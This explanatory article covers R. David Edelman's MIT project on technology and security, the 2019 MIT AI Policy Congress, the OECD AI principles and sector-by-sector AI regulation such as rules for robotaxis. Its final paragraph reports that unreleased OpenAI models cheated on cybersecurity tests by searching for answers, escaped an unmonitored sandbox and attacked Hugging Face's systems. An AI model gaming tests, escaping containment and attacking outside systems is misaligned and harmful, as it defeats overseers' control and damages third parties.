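# R. David Edelman's MIT Project on Technology, the Economy, and National Security

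## What the project is and why it began in 2017

The Project on Technology, the Economy, and National Security (TENS) is a policy research program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its director is R. David Edelman, who spent six years in the Obama White House working on cybersecurity and the digital economy. MIT announced the project on March 8, 2017, about seven weeks after Obama left office, according to a summary on the Benton Institute's page *Massachusetts Institute of Technology*. Its subjects include cybersecurity between governments, privacy, artificial intelligence (AI) and self-driving vehicles. Edelman wants it to bring together the researchers who study these subjects and the officials who make policy on them.

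The project belongs to MIT's Internet Policy Research Initiative (IPRI), which joins computer science with public policy and is part of the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). Edelman's appointment spanned CSAIL and the Center for International Studies (CIS), a social science center that runs MIT's Security Studies Program and made him a research fellow. CIS's director, the political scientist Richard Samuels, said in the center's *Technology and national security expert, David Edelman, joins MIT* (2017) that he looked to Edelman to help build "the critical bridge between CSAIL and CIS."

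IPRI was then about two years old. In November 2014 the Hewlett Foundation had given $45 million to three universities, $15 million of it to MIT, to start programs on cybersecurity policy. Daniel Weitzner, the CSAIL research scientist who led MIT's program, said in Campus Technology's *Hewlett Grants $45 Million to Berkeley, MIT, Stanford for Cyber Security Policy* (2014) that the field had "growing urgency, but no metrics and little science." He compared it to environmental policy with no way to measure carbon in the atmosphere and no science for judging what it costs to cut it. IPRI followed in 2015, with Weitzner as founding director. It drew faculty and students from engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and MIT's business school, according to the Hewlett Foundation's grant page *Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (2021).

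Weitzner, who hired Edelman, said in MIT CSAIL's *Former White House adviser to lead new cybersecurity project at MIT* that Edelman's time in government and his scholarship in international relations would help IPRI find research agendas for "the most pressing problems faced by policymakers." The laboratory promised regular seminars, publications and a community of experts in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It did not name any other staff or state a budget.

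### From cyber diplomacy to economic policy

Edelman's government career, like the project, had spanned national security and economic policy. He started at the State Department, where he helped found the Office of Cyber Affairs and became the lead US negotiator on internet issues at the United Nations. From 2010 to 2012 he was the first Director for International Cyber Policy at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy. He then moved to domestic policy, as an adviser in the Office of Science and Technology Policy and finally as special assistant to the president at the National Economic Council, where he coordinated digital economy policy across the government. MIT described him in 2017 as the only policymaker to have served Obama in all three White House bodies.

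While Edelman worked on economic policy, he also represented the economic and science offices at the National Security Council's Deputies Committee, according to MIT Seminar XXI's *R. David Edelman*, so he made the economic case in meetings about security. He later described part of his government work as fitting together free trade, innovation, intellectual property, human rights, national defense and a secure global internet.

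### One infrastructure, two conversations

The MIT Center for International Studies' *précis Interview* (2019), published two years after the project's founding, gives the fullest account of its reasoning. In it, Edelman starts from the premise that the cables carrying traffic for Cyber Command, the US military's command for operations in computer networks, also carry shopping orders and tweets. Economic and security policy therefore concern the same infrastructure, and in his view technology "unifies the economic and security conversations in a way that is unusual." If he is right, an official who writes rules for online commerce also changes the conditions under which the military and its adversaries operate, even if no one at the Pentagon knows about the rules.

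Edelman said that governments had dealt with commons and with shared ownership before, and he was "not completely sure" that cybersecurity differs from older fields of security at all. But he thought officials now needed technical understanding to handle these familiar problems. Many lacked it, and the people who had it worked in laboratories and rarely spoke to them. Edelman said he had found this dialogue missing in government ten years earlier, and that the project existed to get researchers and policymakers "in the same room and speaking the same language." He was reporting his own experience, and he offered no measure of how often the two groups meet or how much policy suffers when they don't.

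Edelman's views on social media show how he thinks technical, economic and security questions get tangled. In 2019 several large platforms were asking the government to regulate them, which he called "a cop-out." The platforms had long moderated content. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the US law that shields them from liability for what users post, had always had exceptions, such as for child exploitation. Congress had also required platforms to act once they learned of copyright infringement (Edelman placed this in the early 2000s; the Digital Millennium Copyright Act dates from 1998). The moderation tools worked well enough that YouTube could reject a video because copyrighted music was playing in the room where someone filmed it.

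Edelman argued that platforms could moderate much better than they did, so the remaining question was whether the government or the company should set the standards. The First Amendment, which bars the US government from abridging free speech, weighs strongly against the government setting them. That would leave the decision to the companies, but a few of them host most public discussion. Edelman implied, but did not say, that when one company's ban can cut a speaker off from much of the audience, its house rules start to look like limits on speech itself. A question about content then turns into what he called "almost theological" debates about the First Amendment. If many platforms really competed, he thought, the debate would narrow to how to tailor regulations carefully to different kinds of platform, since nobody wants to use a service full of spam or foreign agents' lies.

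The diagnosis is more convincing than the implied cure. A copyright filter compares an upload with a recording the owner supplied, and no such reference copy exists for new disinformation, so YouTube's success with music is little evidence of how well a platform could catch a foreign influence campaign. Competition helps only if users recognize such a campaign, because otherwise they have no reason to leave the platform that hosts it. Still, the example supports the premise. Competition policy deals with the size of the companies and intelligence agencies deal with the foreign agents, and an official who sees only one of the two will misjudge the problem.

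When asked to grade the United States on how it handles technological change, Edelman said Congress's mark "would not make any of my MIT students happy." He thought a handful of members, some newly elected, took technology seriously, and he wished there were more. He was less critical of the executive branch, where he thought no cabinet member would now boast of leaving technology to junior staff. He commended the Trump administration for its executive order on AI, but granted that complaints about its lack of new money and detail might be fair. He said the real grade would depend on outcomes that nobody could yet see. Among other countries, he singled out Estonia, whose citizens pay taxes and vote online, for its leadership in cybersecurity and in governing technology at home.

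Edelman advised researchers not to chase headlines, though his job was to make research useful to officials. Companies innovate and governments announce policy faster than basic research can move, so scholars who start from the day's news tend to finish too late. In his experience, the research that lasted and proved most useful for policy started from the most interesting questions. He thought MIT's laboratories already produced plenty of work that mattered to policy but explained it poorly. His advice is somewhat at odds with Weitzner's hope for research on policymakers' most pressing problems. The two are compatible only if those problems change slowly, and Edelman didn't say how researchers should identify the ones that do.

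### The agenda of 2017 and IPRI's research

Edelman gave an interview to *The Washington Post* in the week of the announcement, and the Daily Herald reprinted it as *What former Obama technology adviser says about on robots, jobs and cyberwarfare*. About half of it concerns automation and work. Edelman rejected the idea that the country could simply train displaced workers to code. He described a formula behind TechHire, an Obama program for technical jobs that need no four-year degree, such as maintaining hotel Wi-Fi or administering a personnel database. A community college or similar school teaches the students, employers specify the exact skills and certificates they want, and a city government takes part. He admitted he had no answer for people who cannot easily change occupation or want to stay where they live.

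He could imagine federal aid for workers who lose their jobs to automation, modeled on the existing program for workers who lose jobs to trade. He was less enthusiastic about a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Most American social programs aim support at people who need it, and he thought advocates of a universal payment had not adequately answered economists who object to paying people who don't need the money. He also said universities should find out what works in job retraining.

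On cyberwar, Edelman looked for limits that rival governments might accept. He thought China's leaders acted from deep insecurity and would welcome limits that required them to give up little. China operates the Three Gorges Dam, for instance, so it has its own reasons to favor a ban on attacking dams. Russia had long negotiated with the United States on hard subjects, especially nuclear arms. When asked whether the new White House would back Microsoft's proposal for a kind of Geneva Convention on cyberwarfare, he replied that other countries could write a regional treaty without the United States, and that by withdrawing from such talks it would only lose its say in them.

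The project was an unusual program compared with the research areas of MIT's Internet Policy Research Initiative (IPRI). MIT's catalogue entry for IPRI lists six areas, and IPRI's research page lists a somewhat different six. Neither list is dated or includes the project's name.

| Subject | Announced for the project (MIT CSAIL) | IPRI areas in the catalogue (MIT) | IPRI's research page (MIT Internet Policy Research Initiative) |
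|---|---|---|---|
| Security | International cybersecurity | Cybersecurity; critical infrastructure security | Cybersecurity and cyber risk |
| Privacy | Privacy and surveillance | Privacy | Privacy |
| AI | Artificial intelligence | Machine explanation and accountability | AI policy |
| Vehicles | Autonomous vehicles | None | None |
| Networks | None | Networks; the Internet experience | Networks; decentralized web |
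| Programming for beginners | None | None | App Inventor |

Security, privacy and AI appear on all three lists, but the terms cover different work. IPRI describes its cybersecurity research as building technical tools, risk models and metrics, which is Weitzner's program of 2014. Edelman's questions about what China or Russia would agree to belong to international relations, and no heading on either IPRI list covers them. Neither list includes jobs or retraining, and CSAIL also left them out of the project's announced subjects. CSAIL said only that the project would "build on MIT's contributions" in the four fields, which did not commit it to any particular study. Most likely, the project added a diplomat's and an economic adviser's concerns to an engineering group, mostly through Edelman, and IPRI never made it a research area of its own.

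### Titles, teaching and present status

Edelman has held at least three overlapping titles at MIT. He was project director in the 2017 announcements, in the May 2019 interview, and in *Dr R David Edelman* (2020), a December 2020 biography from the Institute for Education, a Washington nonprofit. A biography from Seminar XXI, an MIT program on national security, lists him as IPRI's Director of Public Policy, while Brookings' *R. David Edelman* lists him as an IPRI Distinguished Fellow. Both predate the May 2024 release of his book on cyber warfare. Project Liberty's *Dr. R. David Edelman* (2024) also lists him as a Distinguished Fellow in November 2024.

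Edelman teaches in MIT's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, according to his 2020 and Seminar XXI biographies, but neither names a course. IPRI's faculty offer engineers a class on the foundations of information policy and run another with Georgetown's law school, in which mixed teams of engineering and law students draft privacy legislation. MIT's catalogue does not link Edelman to either class.

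By 2024 his main job was probably at TAE Technologies, a fusion energy company. TAE Technologies' *Leadership* lists him as chief policy and global affairs officer and says he joined after five years of teaching and research at MIT. Counting five years from March 2017 suggests he joined in about 2022, and TAE Technologies (2024) was calling him its policy chief by March 2024. *Leadership* also says he "remains" a Distinguished Fellow at IPRI.

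Some sources still use Edelman's older title, director of the project. MIT Technology Review's *R. David Edelman*, for a 2025 conference, lists his job as Distinguished Fellow, but the biography below it calls him director of the project. Moody's, the credit rating firm, used nearly the same biography for a 2026 event. That text omits his 2024 book and his Brookings fellowship, so the organizers were probably reusing an old biography, and it is poor evidence that the project still runs. MIT ILP's *R David Edelman*, in MIT's directory for companies, also lists him as project director, and the only recent work it includes is the 2024 book.

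IPRI still exists. A February 2026 CSAIL page, *Ilaria Liccardi*, lists Weitzner and five colleagues among IPRI's leads, but not Edelman. In April 2026, MIT's events calendar showed no recent or upcoming IPRI events, though the group may simply advertise elsewhere. The only evidence of the project from 2026 is a title in a recycled biography, with no seminars, publications or new members. The project has most likely been dormant since Edelman moved into industry, though MIT does not appear to have announced its end.

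## The January 2019 AI Policy Congress

On January 15, 2019, the project's host, IPRI, brought officials, researchers and executives to MIT for the first MIT AI Policy Congress, a day of discussion about how to govern AI. IPRI organized the event and hosted it jointly with the MIT Quest for Intelligence, the university's AI research program, according to MIT News' *AI, the law, and our future*. The project was not a named host, but Edelman spoke as its director. He probably had a large part in shaping the day, since he presented the concept and agenda to the audience, according to MIT CSAIL's *AI Policy Congress* (2019), and gave closing remarks.

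The 25 speakers included two former White House chiefs of staff, former cabinet secretaries, policy chiefs from homeland security and defense, company executives, civil society leaders and researchers. Every American official MIT News quoted had already left government. The speakers sat on seven panels, and the organizers gave each panel a question.

| Panel | Question |
|---|---|
| Transportation and safety | How much safety risk is acceptable, who decides, and how should developers build and validate systems in the meantime? |
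| Manufacturing and labor | Where are machines displacing workers, and how should society respond now and plan ahead? |
| Healthcare | How can AI improve medical decisions without harming safety, reliability or equity? |
| Criminal justice and fairness | How can people detect and control the biases that new systems take over from old social and legal inequities? |
| National security and defense | Can arms control work for technologies that are partly open source? |
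| International perspectives | How can international organizations build consensus on issues that countries have not settled at home? |
| Governance of AI systems | What concrete steps should officials, researchers, companies and citizens take? |

The MIT Internet Policy Research Initiative's AI policy page lists written accounts of five of these panels. Grace Abuhamad wrote about the transportation and international panels, Willie Boag about the labor and healthcare panels, and Nicolas Rothbacher about the criminal justice panel. The page lists no account of the national security panel.

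Antonio Torralba, who directed the Quest, opened with an introduction to the technology. He said that by 2015 an AI system had outperformed the average person at classifying images. Progress in each field depended on how much data researchers could get, and they could get more text than medical data, partly because the law protects health records. He also discussed a possible trade-off, at least for now, between a system's accuracy and people's ability to explain its output.

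### The OECD meeting and the lesson in machine learning

IPRI held the Congress alongside a meeting of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which then had 36 members, mostly rich democracies. The OECD had formed an expert group in 2018 to work out principles for AI. World Privacy Forum's *OECD AI Expert Group; WPF delegate* dates the group's third meeting to January 15–17, while MIT News describes a two-day meeting. Most likely the experts attended the Congress on January 15 and held their own sessions over the next two days. Members of the group showed the Congress their draft principles, four months before governments adopted the final version.

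On Wednesday the OECD experts took a half-day class. Hal Abelson, an MIT computer science professor, guided them as they trained and tested a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal settings until its answers fit a set of examples. Testing uses new examples, to find out whether the network learned a general pattern or only memorized the old ones. Michael Dukakis Institute's *The first MIT AI Policy Congress* identifies the students as members of the expert group, so people who were working on the principles did the exercise themselves. (The institute, a Boston think tank, gets the date of the Congress wrong by three days, so it is not an ideal witness.)

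The class came closer than anything else IPRI arranged that week to the project's aim of helping researchers and officials understand each other. An official who has seen a network do well on familiar examples and badly on new ones has a concrete reason to ask a vendor which people it tested its product on. It is unknown whether the class affected the experts' drafting.

### Can patient data be anonymous?

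The healthcare panel led to the sharpest dispute MIT News reported. Regina Barzilay, an MIT computer scientist, presented her work on using machine learning to find cancer earlier in mammograms. She thought policy could help by giving researchers more data and making such tools easier to test across populations. Tom Price, a former secretary of health and human services in the Trump administration, said that "de-identified data is absolutely the key" to further progress. De-identified records leave out names and other details that directly identify a patient.

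Some MIT researchers in the audience objected that nobody can make patient data completely anonymous. The usual argument is that the details left after names are removed, such as a birth year, a district and the dates of hospital visits, may fit only one person. Anyone with a second database that includes names can then match the records to names.

Price and the researchers could both be right, because removing names can make sharing records much less risky without eliminating the risk. But US health privacy law mostly stops applying once a record counts as de-identified, so it no longer protects a patient whose record can still be traced to them.

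Since data can't be made perfectly anonymous, Weitzner wanted people to agree on which uses of it to permit and which to forbid, and to hold organizations accountable for what they do with it. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had chaired Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, gave what amounts to an example when he discussed the fear that insurers would use AI to predict who will fall ill and then refuse to cover them. Furman thought the best remedy was to stop insurers from denying coverage over pre-existing conditions, whether or not they used AI, as the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, already did.

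A rule like this takes away the insurer's reason to misuse the prediction, however it got the data. But it doesn't apply to life insurers, because that part of the Act covers only health insurance. Rules on use also depend on someone noticing the misuse, which is hard once copies of the data have spread. So Weitzner's proposal works better as an addition to de-identification than as a replacement for it.

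### Too much AI or too little?

Furman also said that "the real problem with artificial intelligence is we don't have enough of it." MIT News did not report his reasons. Carol Rose, who led the Massachusetts chapter of the American Civil Liberties Union, was worried about overuse, at least in law enforcement. She said some "junk science" was already in tools that companies were marketing to the police. "Sometimes I worry we have an AI hammer looking for a nail," she said. She named Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab as a leader in evaluating such tools. Buolamwini had founded a group that scrutinizes facial recognition.

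Furman and Rose disagreed less than these quotations suggest. Furman was talking about AI in general and Rose about one market for it, and she too saw "tremendous promise" if data scientists and the police worked together. It is consistent to want more software that reads mammograms and less that picks out suspects, because the two uses differ in whom mistakes harm and who can find them. A hospital that buys a bad cancer detector will eventually see the tumors the detector missed, but a police department may never learn that its software identified the wrong person, and the suspect may not know that the software exists.

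Jim Baker, a former general counsel of the FBI, said it was obvious that government bodies need to be transparent about how they use AI. This is important because without transparency, outsiders like Buolamwini can't test the tools, and the junk science Rose described stays in use.

The visiting policymakers were probably closer to Furman's view. The Michael Dukakis Institute (2019), summarizing Steve Lohr's report in *The New York Times*, wrote that they agreed AI should be free to flourish. Osamu Sudoh, a senior adviser to the Japanese government, described his country's heavy investment in AI, with an emphasis on start-ups, small companies and young people.

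### Arms control for code that anyone can copy

Neither IPRI's overview nor MIT News reports how the national security panel answered its question. The question is hard because inspectors can count missiles and visit the factories that make them, but they cannot count copies of an open-source program, which anyone can make in seconds. A treaty that banned states from possessing a published algorithm would therefore be close to worthless.

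The word "partly" in the question matters because a military AI system also needs chips, data that its owner keeps private and usually a vehicle or weapon to control, all of which governments could try to limit. They could also restrict how the system is used rather than its code. Edelman had suggested something similar for cyberwar in 2017, when he argued that China might accept a ban on attacking dams. Limits on use can be hard to enforce, however, because other states may discover a violation only after the attack and then have to prove who was responsible.

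### Brynjolfsson's forecast

Daniela Rus, the director of CSAIL, gave the transportation panel a forecast about driverless cars. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who directed MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, told the labor panel that what machine learning could do was "much more narrow" than the range of skills most jobs need, and that this would be "the status quo for a number of years."

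Brynjolfsson based this on his own research, which broke a wide variety of occupations into tasks and assessed which ones machine learning could do. It could do some tasks in many occupations but could not do every task in any occupation. He therefore expected employers to redesign many jobs but seldom to replace workers with machines. He thought this would take "years, if not decades."

Other experts thought much the same at the time. *The technical landscape*, a chapter in a 2019 OECD report, classed even the most advanced systems as narrow and gave AlphaGo, Google's program that plays the board game Go, as its example.

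The forecast that AI would stay narrow held for roughly four years. In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system, partly to clarify that it covered generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. By 2026 a single general-purpose model could write software, prove mathematical theorems and carry out long assignments with little supervision. Read literally, Brynjolfsson was right, since four years is arguably "a number of years," but a government that had planned its schools and retraining programs around narrow AI would have planned badly. Torralba had hinted at the change when he said that progress follows data and that language had more data than fields like healthcare. The general-purpose systems did grow out of language models.

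The claim about whole occupations is harder to judge. Brynjolfsson's results describe the machine learning of 2019, so they don't show whether today's systems could do every task in some job. His idea of redesign has held up in programming, where many people now tell a model what code to write and check the result. That change took years, and his estimate of "decades" looks less plausible than it did.

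### From the draft to the OECD principles

The OECD had been working on AI for almost three years before its experts came to MIT. G7 ministers discussed AI in Japan in April 2016, according to the timeline in AISIS's *Outcomes of the Policy Session* (2019). Karine Perset of the OECD said in the Internet Governance Forum's *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that Japan then encouraged the organization to analyze AI and hold events. These produced fairly broad agreement that the world needed high-level principles.

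According to the background notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the digital policy committee agreed in May 2018 to form the expert group, which had over 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. At the time of the Congress, it planned to release its final version in Dubai in February. It did finish there, at its last meeting, according to the World Government Summit's *AIGO expert group meeting in partnership with OECD*.

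The committee used the experts' text to develop a draft Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the draft at a special meeting on March 14–15. Ministers adopted it on May 22. The 36 OECD members signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). At a summit in Osaka in June, the leaders of the G20, which also includes China and Russia, welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's.

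The Recommendation has five principles. AI should benefit people and the planet, and it should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. The other three call for transparency, for robustness and safety, and for accountability. The Recommendation also gives governments five recommendations, on matters such as research funding and preparing for labor market changes. An OECD recommendation is not legally binding, which probably helped 42 governments agree so fast. Their agreement also suggests, in answer to the international panel's question, that countries can agree on general values while still arguing about the details at home.

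MIT's IPRI hosted one of the four meetings while the text was still open to change. Two MIT researchers, Taylor Reynolds and Jonathan Frankle, belonged to the group, according to the OECD list of participants. In the OECD's 2019 report on AI, *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, Perset, Nishigata and Aranda thank Reynolds and Frankle for their contributions, and the OECD credits IPRI with developing the section on transportation.

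However, much of the content predates the MIT meeting. OECD slides from October 10, 2018, already mention explaining how systems reach their results, detecting bias and letting people challenge the outcome. The group's subgroups on defining AI and on the life cycle of AI systems had four co-moderators, none of them from MIT. The OECD's sentence thanking IPRI also thanks the United Arab Emirates' AI ministry for hosting a meeting. Neither Edelman nor Weitzner is on the list of participants.

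Showing that MIT influenced the principles would require a passage that changed after January 15 and evidence that someone at MIT had asked for the change. The OECD's history of the text contains neither. IPRI's overview called principles only "a necessary start" and called for the next discussions to go sector by sector, and Edelman asked in closing whether "AI governance" was the right frame. The OECD's principles apply to every sector alike, so the sector-by-sector approach, the Congress's most distinctive idea, did not shape their structure. IPRI contributed usefully to a process that others had started and led, but Edelman's project made no visible contribution.

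### Was there a second Congress?

Edelman's biographies call the Congress annual, but there is no sign that it ever met again. IPRI's AI policy page has entries as late as 2025 and mentions only the "inaugural" Congress of 2019.

MIT later held similar events under another name and with a different organizer. The AI Policy Forum, an effort of MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing, held its first symposium in May 2021, according to Government Technology's *From Principle to Practice* (2021). Speakers there wanted countries to commit to common AI principles, much as they had agreed to manage nuclear weapons. The forum also held an online event on law, auditing, healthcare and mobility, according to the Social Science Research Council. These subjects overlap with those of the Congress, but the college presented the forum as something new. The word "annual" most likely describes what IPRI intended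 in 2019.

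## AI policy after the Congress: driverless cars and rules by sector

Edelman closed the Congress in January 2019 by asking whether "AI governance" was "the right frame at all." Medicine, criminal justice and transportation had their own statutes, agencies and courts long before anyone applied machine learning to them. MIT News reported that he thought all governance might soon deal with AI in some way, which would leave little for a separate field of AI governance to do. The alternative is sector-specific regulation, or governing AI through the rules of the field where people use it. Edelman later argued for this in print and helped lead an MIT task force that applied it to driverless cars.

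### One classifier, three jobs

Image classifiers illustrate the case for sector rules. A classifier scores how likely a picture is to show a certain thing, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a yes. A lower threshold catches more real cases but raises more false alarms, so choosing one means deciding which mistake is worse. Much the same technology can look for tumors in mammograms, match a face on a security camera to a suspect, or spot pedestrians so that a car can steer around them.

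In mammography, a missed tumor can kill the patient, while a false alarm usually leads to a second scan or a biopsy. A hospital therefore wants a program with a low threshold for flagging possible tumors, and a radiologist to check what it flags. The Food and Drug Administration reviews most software of this kind before companies can sell it.

For the police, a false match is the more serious mistake because it can put an innocent person in jail. If a program wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons, a search of 10 million driver's license photos would turn up about 100 wrong people. No federal agency has to approve such a program before the police use it. Courts, state laws and city bans set the limits.

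A driverless car that fails to detect a pedestrian may kill them, and one that brakes hard for a shadow may cause a crash behind it. Nobody has time to check the program's answer, and the victims can include people who never agreed to ride in the car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets safety standards for vehicles, while the states largely decide which ones may drive on their roads.

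Any single accuracy standard for image classifiers would be too lax for one of these jobs or too strict for another.

### What Edelman wanted from Washington and Brussels

In February 2019, a month after the Congress, President Trump signed an executive order on AI. Edelman gave it qualified praise that May. He told the MIT Center for International Studies that he had written half a dozen similar documents and knew that a president's signature "doesn't just happen overnight." He also credited the administration with trying to build international consensus on AI, which many people did not expect of Trump's foreign policy.

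The order had told the White House budget office to advise agencies on regulating AI. Edelman reviewed the draft guidance in *The Washington Post* in January 2020. MIT News credits the piece to him, and MIT CSAIL's *WaPo op-ed* has the full text. He liked that the draft set procedures instead of more ethical aspirations, because it would require agencies to list the risks of AI systems and guard against them. He objected that it left out the government's own use of AI, just as cities like San Francisco were rushing to ban official use of facial recognition.

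Edelman argued more broadly that AI is "a tool, with innumerable uses," so governments should regulate the uses. Nobody complains that the United States has no policy for the programming language C++. The new president of the European Commission had called for one comprehensive AI law. Edelman suggested that the European Parliament instead send her 20 or 30 bills, each building on existing law for one part of the economy.

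Edelman's best example of why rules should differ by sector was whether AI systems must explain their decisions. Many people think European privacy law gives everyone a right to a readable explanation. Edelman thought that aviation safety probably does require people to understand every decision an autopilot makes. But he thought a safe and effective program for diagnosing cancer should be legal even if it can't explain its conclusions, just as Tylenol is legal even though scientists aren't sure how it relieves pain.

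The medical half of this argument is weaker than it looks, because explanations help people find mistakes that accuracy tests can miss. For example, a program that has learned to recognize one hospital's scanner instead of tumors can seem accurate until another hospital uses it. Still, this is a dispute about how to test medical software, and medical regulators are better placed to settle it than legislators writing a general AI law.

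Edelman thought that rules drafted by the Department of Housing and Urban Development would have let real estate developers sidestep fair housing laws if they used even primitive AI. The department is the kind of sector regulator he wanted in charge, but he thought the general guidance from the White House might have prevented its mistake. So sector agencies can adapt old rules badly, and someone outside the sector has to check them.

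In *Averting a Crisis of Confidence in Artificial Intelligence*, an undated German Marshall Fund essay, Edelman wrote that regulators should start by finding out how companies in their field use AI. They should then consider what happens when a system performs badly (or exceptionally well), and adapt their rules and enforcement to the resulting harms. A bank that rejects a loan would owe people a different kind of explanation from a board that denies parole, and the maker of a cargo drone would have to prove something different from the maker of a hiring program.

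He didn't rule out common rules, and expected shared practices and methods of evaluation to emerge once the sectors had done this work. The United States and Europe might develop them jointly, as they had already agreed on vehicle safety standards. The European Union took the opposite order, starting with a single AI Act in 2024. The Act sorts AI systems largely by what people use them for, though, so it is closer to Edelman's view than an omnibus law might seem.

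### The mobility task force

MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing launched the AI Policy Forum in 2020 to turn general principles into guidance for particular fields. IPRI did not formally control the forum, but it announced the first symposium as another major step in the work it had begun at the Congress, according to MIT CSAIL's *AI Policy Forum*. The forum set up task forces on mobility, finance and health care. Its leaders recognized that there was "unlikely to be any singular national AI policy," according to MIT News' *MIT researchers* (2021). Edelman wrote nearly the same thing in his German Marshall Fund essay. He may have helped with the forum's wording, or the view may have been common at MIT by then.

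Edelman co-chaired the AI Policy Forum's task force on mobility, according to the forum's 2022 symposium page. Each task force was to bring together technical and policy experts from around the world, work for several months and hold at least one workshop. The results would go into an "AI Policy Framework," which the forum described at its launch as a tool for governments to measure their own progress.

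The mobility group presented preliminary proposals at the symposium on May 6–7, 2021, but the forum does not appear to have published their text or a list of the group's members. The symposium's speakers included Nat Beuse of the driverless vehicle company Aurora, who had been the US Department of Transportation's head safety regulator for autonomous vehicles. Laura Major, chief technology officer at Motional, another developer, also spoke, as did Darran Anderson, who directed strategy and innovation at the Texas Department of Transportation. Any of them may have advised the task force, but speaking at the symposium doesn't show that they belonged to it.

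A class that October gives a better idea of what sector rules look like in practice. MIT's *Week 6* (2021), a plan for one meeting of the university's course on internet policy, assigned Edelman's op-ed and a video of the task force's panel. (It doesn't name the regular teacher.) The students then played officials at the Department of Transportation, split into three agencies:

- The highway safety agency considered Nuro's R2, a small delivery vehicle with no room for passengers.
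- The agency for trucks and buses considered TuSimple's long-haul truck with no driver.
- The Federal Aviation Administration considered a delivery drone from Wing, a sister company of Google.

Each group could approve the product, approve it with conditions, allow only testing, or refuse. It had to weigh safety against economic growth, jobs, inequality and convenience, and consider how its answer might change as the technology improved. All three products are robots that deliver goods, but even within transportation they fall under different agencies and bodies of law.

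Jinhua Zhao of MIT moderated a panel on autonomous vehicles at the forum's second symposium, in May 2022. The organizers asked how to make the vehicles serve people with poor access to transportation and fit in with public transit, how to weigh safety against congestion and emissions, and how to keep innovating while earning the public's trust. The speakers included executives from two robotaxi companies, Cruise and Zoox. Edelman was listed as a speaker at the symposium, but not on this panel. MIT News' report on the symposium, *Exploring emerging topics in artificial intelligence policy*, barely mentions the discussion of vehicles, so the panel's answers are unknown.

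In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits. The state didn't need an AI law to do this, because it already controlled who could drive on its roads. Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis in 2024.

By then the forum had probably stopped work. MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *MIT AI Policy Forum* describes it in the past tense and mentions no finished framework. It lists three events, the last in September 2022. The forum said at its launch that its success would depend on turning agreement about principles into "actionable outcomes," and by that standard the mobility group has few public results.

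### Rus's forecast and the robotaxis of 2026

Daniela Rus had told the Congress in 2019 that driverless cars might be possible in some slow, simple settings within about five years. They did worse on complicated or fast roads and struggled in bad weather. Partly for these reasons, many autonomous vehicles seemed likely to let a human take over. But Rus noted that drivers would have to do this instantly, while studies found they needed about nine seconds, in which a car at 60 miles an hour travels almost 800 feet.

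The forecast was sound, and if anything too cautious. In October 2020, Waymo, another sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public on ordinary city streets in Phoenix. By late 2025 it was taking passengers on freeways. Waymo solved the nine-second problem by designing the car to stop safely on its own, so that no passenger ever has to take over. In a talk in Boston, *RoboTaxi Reboot* (2026), John Moavenzadeh, who runs the MIT Mobility Initiative, said that cities were interested in 2016 but the technology wasn't ready, and that by 2025 it was mature.

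Driverless cars are not yet everywhere, although the technology is mature. An MIT research brief in July 2020 predicted that they would take at least a decade to spread over large areas, and longer in rural places and cold climates, according to ITS Digest's *Widespread Autonomous Driving a Decade Away or More* (2020). The brief also predicted that they would arrive region by region, as they have so far.

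Some of the remaining obstacles are political. Governor Kathy Hochul ended Waymo's testing of robotaxis in New York City, Streetsblog NYC (2026) reported in April. Sam Schwartz and Kelly McGuinness responded by calling for a serious debate about the role of such vehicles, which they thought society had failed to have about cars in the 1920s. Participants in a symposium that Georgia Tech (2026) summarized agreed that the central challenge had shifted from the technology's capabilities to fitting the vehicles into a larger transportation system. The MIT panel had taken up that question, among others, in 2022.

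This is good evidence for Edelman's approach. A general AI law could require Waymo to test its software, but it wouldn't settle whether robotaxis in New York should compete with the subway or where they may stop.

### When the harm comes before the product

In *A Framework for U.S. AI Governance*, MIT scholars Huttenlocher, Ozdaglar and Goldston (2023) extended the sector approach to newer AI systems. They wanted to keep the United States ahead in AI while preventing serious harm to society. An MIT committee advised them on the brief, and its listed members do not include Edelman.

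The brief proposed starting with existing regulators and liability law, according to MIT EECS's *MIT group releases white papers on governance of AI*. A company would state the purpose of its AI tool in advance to make clear which rules apply. For example, a tool that diagnosed illness while posing as a doctor would break the law, as a human impostor would. Users would be responsible for misuse they should have known was dangerous, which the brief called a "fork in the toaster" situation.

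General-purpose models fit this scheme less well, because a model that writes software, gives medical advice and drafts contracts has no single purpose to state. The brief dealt with this by dividing responsibility, so that the company selling a service would be liable first, but the maker of the underlying model might share the blame if the model didn't perform as promised. This helps after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't help a health regulator and a bank regulator notice that the same flaw in one model is causing trouble in both fields.

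Huttenlocher said of relying on existing agencies, "We're not saying that's sufficient." He and his co-authors wanted public standards for auditing AI. They also suggested that the government consider chartering a self-regulatory body for the industry, similar to the one that oversees American stockbrokers. It would specialize in AI and work across sectors, so the brief had already moved some way from a purely sector-by-sector approach.

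A bigger problem for it arose in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing unreleased models on a set of cybersecurity challenges. The models looked for the answers online instead of solving the problems. OpenAI had put them in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment meant to keep them off the internet, but nobody was monitoring them and they had plenty of time and computing power. They eventually broke out and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

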